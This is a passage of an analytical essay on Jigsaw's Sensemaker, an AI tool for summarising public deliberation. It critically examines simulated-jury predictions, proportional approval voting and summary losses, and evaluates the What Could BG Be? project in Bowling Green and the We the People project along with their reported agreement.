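The later version of Sensemaker starts from a survey. According to Jigsaw's instructions, participants answer open questions and an AI interviewer asks follow-up questions. Gemini identifies topics and specific opinions within them, then extracts quotes that represent each opinion. Classifiers score the quotes for qualities such as reasoning, personal stories and curiosity, and the report shows the most constructive quotes first by default. As in the first version, Gemini builds its summaries in stages, from quotes to opinions to topics to an overview.

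This format can capture reasons that a vote leaves out. Someone who votes against closing a street may dislike the whole idea or only the proposed date, and a follow-up question can reveal which. But the answers don't show how many people would accept a particular compromise, because participants use different words and may not mention the same issues.

Sensemaker uses Gemini to write propositions based on participants' answers, then tests them on a simulated jury. For each participant, a model uses that person's answers to predict whether they would agree with each proposition. The software ranks the propositions by these predictions to identify those "likely to receive broad agreement". Jigsaw suggests that organizers can use these in later validation polls, where real people vote.

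The poll is essential because the two versions of Sensemaker use different evidence for agreement. In the first version, 70 percent agreement means that 70 percent of the people who voted on a statement supported it, while in the later one it would mean that a model predicted 70 percent of participants would support it. If a resident writes only that buses should run later at night, the jury may have to predict whether she would accept a higher sales tax to pay for them.

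The wording may also change after the jury has finished, because Jigsaw provides an optional tool that rewrites propositions in simpler language and instructs users to run it after the ranking. A simpler sentence may lose the condition that made a compromise acceptable, and only a poll that uses the final wording can test whether people still accept the compromise.

### Choosing a balanced set of propositions

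If organizers choose the propositions with the most predicted support, they may end up with only propositions that the largest group favors. Jigsaw's sample command for the jury includes an option called run_pav_selection. PAV usually stands for proportional approval voting, a method of choosing several winners so that large groups don't decide all of them.

Under this rule, each participant gives a selection 1 point for the first proposition in it that they approve of, 1/2 point for the second, and 1/3 point for the third. The selection with the most points wins.

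In a hypothetical group of nine residents, six approve of parking, a wider road and a new garage. The other three approve only of a bike lane. The report has room for three propositions.

| Selection | Points from the six | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, road, garage | 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Parking, road, bike lane | 6 × (1 + 1/2) = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 12 |

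Each car proposal has twice as much support as the bike lane, so a simple count would select all three car proposals. Proportional approval voting replaces one of them with the bike lane. If only one resident wanted the bike lane, the selection that includes it would get 10 points and the three car proposals would win.

A selection with the highest possible score always passes the justified representation test from the previous section. Suppose it fails. Then at least *n/k* people agree on some proposition but approve of nothing selected, where *n* is the number of participants and *k* the number of places. Adding their proposition would gain at least *n/k* points. A participant who approves of *j* selected propositions would lose 1/*j* points if any one of them were removed, so that participant's losses over all *j* add up to 1 point. Across all participants, these losses total at most *n*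 − *n/k*, because the members of the excluded group lose no points. At least one of the *k* propositions can therefore be removed with a loss of less than *n/k* points. Replacing it with the group's proposition would raise the score, so the original selection didn't have the highest possible score.

Readers could mistake such a list for points that everyone accepts, although most participants in the example reject the bike lane. The guarantee also applies only to the votes the rule receives. If the jury predicts a minority's votes badly, the selection may not represent the minority's real views.

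### How accurate is a simulated jury?

Jigsaw's instructions give no accuracy figure for the jury, and there is little evidence that similar systems are accurate. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check the predictions behind their Diverse Approval ranking. *Beyond Majority*, an MIT thesis on ways to find common ground, reports an increase in simulated agreement, but its simulations were poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model predicts 70 percent support for statements that about 70 percent of people support. A poorly calibrated simulation may still help screen out weak proposals, but it can't forecast how the public will respond.

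An average accuracy figure would not be enough, because it can hide errors about minorities. Suppose that 56 people in a group of 80 and 6 in a group of 20 would support a proposal. The jury predicts every vote in the large group correctly, but wrongly expects 8 opponents in the small group to agree. It is right about 92 of the 100 people, but only 12 of the 20 in the small group. Predicted support in the small group is 70 percent instead of 30, which raises the group-informed consensus from 0.22 to 0.47 and makes a divisive proposal look like common ground.

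High accuracy can also be easy to achieve. If people agree with 80 percent of the propositions they see, a program that always predicts "agree" is right 80 percent of the time without using anyone's answers. A useful test would compare the jury with that program, report the jury's accuracy for each group, and use propositions that people disagree about.

The number of propositions matters too, because Sensemaker's jury can rank only those the model has written, and the best compromise may not be among them. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) study this problem in the Habermas Machine, which uses language models and simulated votes to write statements for a group. It generates 16 candidate statements in a run, and four independent runs each produce a winner. Chooi and colleagues ask whether such small samples are enough to find common ground. They judge this by a standard based on the proportional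 veto, the idea that a group of participants should be able to block a share of the possible statements roughly equal to its share of all participants.

### What the summaries can lose

Even when the votes are real, a summary can misrepresent them. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Christopher Small and colleagues, 2023) found summarization very promising in a pilot with Anthropic's Claude, but limits on how much text the model could process at once affected the results. Sensemaker summarizes in stages so that it doesn't send the model everything at once. However, a qualification that one stage omits can't reappear in the next, and an invented claim can pass into the overview.

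Citations make fabricated claims easier to detect. According to Jigsaw's documentation, any claim in a summary "should be grounded by representative comments". A reader can check whether a cited comment supports the claim, but would have to read many uncited comments to learn whether that comment is typical.

Summaries can also hide the reasons for a view. One resident may support closing the main street to reduce air pollution, and another because it would raise the value of her shop. "Residents support the closure" is true of both, but they might disagree about every detail of the plan. *Beyond Majority* similarly criticizes majority voting and averaging because they often ignore differences in people's reasoning and certainty.

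Unusual views are especially likely to be left out. In the first version, a statement that arrives late may never get 20 votes, and a subtopic gets at most five themes, however many viewpoints it contains. In the later version, the model puts answers that fit no topic into a category called "Other". Jigsaw's sample commands leave this category out of the files used for quotes, summaries and propositions, so an original idea can be dropped before the jury considers anything. Organizers can also hide whole topics or opinions from the finished report.

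These losses are not inevitable. Chooi and colleagues cite an analysis of the Habermas Machine in which minority participants had a "non-negligible weight". Sensemaker's organizers could include the "Other" answers and publish a list of any topics they hid. They could also ask participants from small groups whether the summary represents them fairly.

Jigsaw is unlikely to make such improvements, because it says the code "is not actively maintained" and offers it as inspiration for other projects. It also warned users of the first version that performance may vary by model. Anyone who runs Sensemaker with a newer model therefore needs to repeat the checks for stability and invented content, and to test the jury against real votes.

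## What did the Kentucky and national conversations show?

Jigsaw and its partners have tried this approach in two large public conversations. In early 2025, people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on them in a project called What Could BG Be? That fall, in a national project called We the People, Americans described what freedom and equality meant to them, then voted on statements AI had written from their answers. The organizers of both projects reported broad agreement.

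### How What Could BG Be? worked

Bowling Green is in Warren County, which had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025. The local chamber of commerce expects 233,000 by 2050, according to the BG 2050 initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Judge-Executive Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, began planning for this growth in 2023 with Innovation Engine, a local consultancy. According to StateScoop, about 100 community leaders contributed at first, and Gorman said the online conversation let the county reach many more people.

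The website asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. People posted ideas and voted on them through Polis from February 14 to March 17, 2025. Sensemaker then grouped the ideas by theme and measured how much agreement they attracted, as Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* explains.

Recruitment relied on local ties. Before the website opened, clergy, teachers and business owners met residents in their living rooms, according to *Democracy in Practice* (Lukensmeyer, 2026), an essay on three American experiments in public participation. The strategic plan also lists churches, schools, the public library, news outlets and a brewery as collaborators.

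According to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 each. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, found a median of 32.5 votes per participant and a maximum of 131.4, so the Kentucky participants cast unusually many votes. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the project the largest town hall in United States history. That claim is doubtful because Lukensmeyer reports that tens of thousands of people joined an online conversation in California about recovery from the 2025 fires.

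Participants submitted 3,940 ideas, so each idea received only about 263 votes on average. The average person voted on about 3 percent of the ideas, far below the median of 15.5 percent in the Polis data that Blair and colleagues studied. If the people who voted on an idea were a random sample of participants, 263 votes would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for an idea with 80 percent support. But a group that made up a tenth of participants would cast only about 26 of those votes, so the margin for that group would be about 15 points.

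Jigsaw says the software produced useful findings "in minutes rather than months". Google Cloud gives a lower figure for the time saved, an average of 28 days of analysis, design and writing. People still did much of the work, since Innovation Engine and data-visualization engineers at Polygraph designed and published the final report.

### What residents agreed on

Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront had "over 80% positive feedback" (*What Could BG Be?*). The public report's other examples of agreement include sidewalks, grocery stores, family-friendly activities, traffic relief on Scottsville Road and flood preparation.

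The AI-written highlights in the report are a weaker guide to agreement because they mostly list what people proposed. For example, they mention a transition to renewable energy but not how much support it had. Lukensmeyer is more impressed by the AI analysis. She praises it for identifying residents' wish that Bowling Green build its own identity instead of copying Nashville, which she argues a generic tool would have missed. The example shows that the analysis preserved a local concern, but it is weaker evidence that the model understood the region, because residents may have made the comparison with Nashville themselves.

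*Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a clearer picture of the disagreements. It prepares the results for the county's 2027 comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. Its "Consensus Index" reflects how evenly support or opposition is spread across clusters of voters, so it is closer to cross-group approval than to a vote count. The document doesn't give a formula for the index, so its categories are hard to check. The table lists some of the findings.

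| Subject | Broad support | Mixed or negative reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | sidewalks, safer crossings, better buses, passenger rail to Nashville | large bypasses, high-speed rail, moving the airport |
| Housing | starter homes, senior housing, building on vacant property | rent regulation, mandates, high-rise towers |
| Utilities | solar power, drainage work before new development | nuclear energy, fluoride, universal energy mandates |
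| Economy | better-paid jobs, apprenticeships, help for small businesses | marketing the city as an "AI capital", more billboards on the interstate |

Residents often agreed on a goal but disagreed about how to pay for it or whether to make it compulsory. Bike lanes were popular, for instance, but support became more mixed when a project needed a major tax increase or made driving less convenient. Voting on each idea separately encouraged agreement on goals, because a resident could approve of better buses, a new museum and lower taxes without choosing between them. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* therefore goes too far in claiming that residents "agree on almost everything".

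People in Bowling Green already agreed on some issues before Jigsaw built Sensemaker. In 2018, more than 2,000 of them used Polis to vote on over 600 statements. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* found that some statements were about divisive subjects such as immigration and LGBTQ rights, but that people mostly wanted to discuss things they agreed on, including traffic, local development and job training. Sensemaker's contribution in 2025 was to help organize a much larger set of ideas.

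### What the county did with the results

Eight volunteer groups, covering subjects such as housing, tourism and public health, considered the results and their own ideas, then wrote recommendations. Innovation Engine combined the recommendations into a plan with nine priority initiatives, and the organizers presented it to the county's governing body, the Fiscal Court, on April 30, 2026. The plan recommends riverfront development, more varied housing, a universal system of childcare and early education, better access to health care, and a larger convention center and hotel.

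This plan gives no vote shares for its proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the votes influenced it. The plan includes the riverfront, but parks and whitewater activities there were already in development. The nine initiatives do not include flooding or traffic on Scottsville Road, two of the public report's examples of agreement. *Community Sentiment Analysis* covers both, so the 2027 comprehensive plan may still address them. However, the analysis paid special attention to ideas that also came up in the volunteer groups, which gives community leaders' priorities extra weight.

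MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) argued that "the real test is whether the government acts on the results". Lukensmeyer also asked how residents will hold leaders to the priorities they expressed. To address this, the organizers plan to work in five-year cycles, with milestones after one and three years and further rounds of public input. This would let residents check progress, but so far the plan contains recommendations without budgets. Gorman told Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* that the county was "focusing on achievable goals without overspending".

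### Who took part in Kentucky?

The 7,890 participants equal about 5 percent of the county's population, and some may have lived elsewhere, because the site was also open to people who worked or spent time in the county. Lukensmeyer writes that roughly 10 percent of the community took part, which is true only if the community means the city, which has about 76,000 residents. By comparison, Warren County voters cast 57,435 ballots in November 2024, according to the Warren County Clerk's *Cumulative Results Report* (2024).

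The participants also chose to take part, so their votes may differ from those of other residents. If 80 percent of participants supported an idea but only half of everyone else did, support in the whole county would be about 52 percent.

Lukensmeyer denies that this was a self-selected group and writes that its demographics "closely mirrored the community". She gives no figures, and according to the public report the organizers stored no demographic data, so nobody can compare the participants with the county by age, race, income or politics. Among residents who voted a straight party ticket in 2024, 62 percent chose the Republicans and 36 percent the Democrats, but the Polis participants may have had a different balance. Her account also differs from Jigsaw's in saying that residents submitted two thousand ideas, in which the AI identified 3,940 concepts.

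Gizmodo notes that town halls seldom draw a large crowd, which is a good reason to collect ideas through an online conversation. But even a large group of volunteers can be unrepresentative, so the county could have tested the most popular ideas in a smaller poll of randomly chosen residents.

### How We the People worked

The Kentucky project inspired a national one, We the People, which the pollster Scott Rasmussen organized with Jigsaw for the country's 250th anniversary. Rasmussen had founded the Napolitan Institute in 2024 to promote the views of ordinary Americans. We the People ran online for just over five weeks in September and October 2025 and had 2,409 participants, including at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts.

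Each person completed three rounds, which *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026) describes as individual expression, collective reflection and validation. Participants first answered questions about freedom and equality, and an AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. They also responded to one another's views and to historic statements. Finally, AI wrote statements meant to express the group's broad agreement, and the participants rated them. The published levels of agreement therefore came from participants' ratings rather than a simulated jury's predictions.

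The participants wrote more than 1.6 million words and spent 2,700 hours on the project, according to Napolitan News Service's *Napolitan Institute's 'We the People' Initiative Unveils What Freedom and Equality Means* (2025). That averages about 660 words and 67 minutes per person, far more than most polls require.

The national sample was also better than Kentucky's. A recruitment firm, Rep Data, found and paid participants and balanced the group by sex, age, race and political affiliation, according to Power 107's *AI polling*. Rasmussen told PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* that the organizers chose people at random. But people who agree to complete three rounds of an online survey may be more patient or more interested in discussion than those who refuse, and balancing the sample by age and party wouldn't remove that difference.

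### The Declaration of American Ideals

On April 23, 2026, Rasmussen presented 27 of the statements as a Declaration of American Ideals. Most had more than 80 percent agreement among participants. To qualify, a statement needed approval from the representatives of at least two-thirds of congressional districts, as Rasmussen explained in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026).

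This threshold is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose that each district has five participants, that three of them must agree for the district to approve, and that 60 percent of people everywhere support a statement. The chance that at least three out of five agree is:

> 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The statement would be expected to win about 68 percent of districts, just enough to qualify. Five people are also too few to represent a district's opinion, so the rule mainly checks that support isn't concentrated in one part of the country.

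The 80 percent figure is stronger evidence of agreement between the parties. If Republicans and Democrats each made up half of the participants, a statement with 80 percent support overall would need at least 60 percent in each party. However, a group that made up a tenth of participants could still unanimously reject such a statement. Napolitan News Service's *A Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) restricts access to detailed tables of results by group, although it directs readers to the institute's website for the data behind the declaration.

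Many of the statements are also easy to accept. Power 107 gives the example that the law should treat everyone alike. Two people can agree with that and still disagree about whether the courts treat everyone equally, or what to do if they don't. Other statements use famous language. The first adapts the 1776 Declaration of Independence, and another borrows Martin Luther King Jr.'s line about judging people by their character, which Rasmussen said was the only statement that no district opposed. Respect for the original texts may account for some of the agreement.

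A woman at the presentation asked how participants would have answered questions about gun control, immigration and January 6. Rasmussen replied that people had doubted they would find common ground with anyone and "were shocked at how much common ground they found on different topics". This didn't answer her question, because none of the statements required participants to decide on the issues she named. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* also announced conversations on "the most urgent issues of today", but the declaration came from the conversation about freedom and equality.

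Ordinary polls conducted without AI find similar agreement on the country's founding principles, but less agreement on whether the country follows them. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 86 percent of registered voters supported the principles, but only 31 percent thought the country practiced them well. A UMass Amherst poll found that three-quarters of Republicans believed the ideals of the Declaration of Independence still guide the nation, while Democrats and independents were evenly split. Among white respondents, 63 percent believed this, compared with 42 percent of African Americans.

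Rasmussen concludes that the United States is "a 10-10-80 nation", in which small groups on the left and right reject the founding ideals and most people share them. He also writes that the results support the main themes of his forthcoming book about a political elite. The votes suggest wide acceptance of the 27 statements, but they don't measure affective polarization. People can share an ideal and still dislike the other party, sometimes because they think it has betrayed that ideal.

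### Did the process make people feel heard?

The share of participants who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40 percent before the conversation to 68 percent afterward, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* (2026). Of the participants, 94 percent felt represented by the conversation, and 89 percent thought a process like this could help more voices be heard. Jigsaw also reports that nearly 80 percent felt they better understood other people's views, even when they disagreed.

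These results are encouraging, and the 28-point rise is large. But the organizers supplied the figures and reported no comparison group, so the effect of the AI is unknown. Participants were also paid, read what others thought and had an hour to express themselves, and any of these could have improved their answers. Some may have given the answers they thought the organizers wanted. If people who disliked the process left before the last round, the final survey would have missed their opinions.

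In a similar project, a deliberation on AI policy, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273. To isolate the effect of the AI, Jigsaw could randomly assign some people to a version with fixed follow-up questions and statements written by human editors. If they felt as heard as people who used the AI version, the chance to speak and read other people's answers would explain that feeling better than the AI would.
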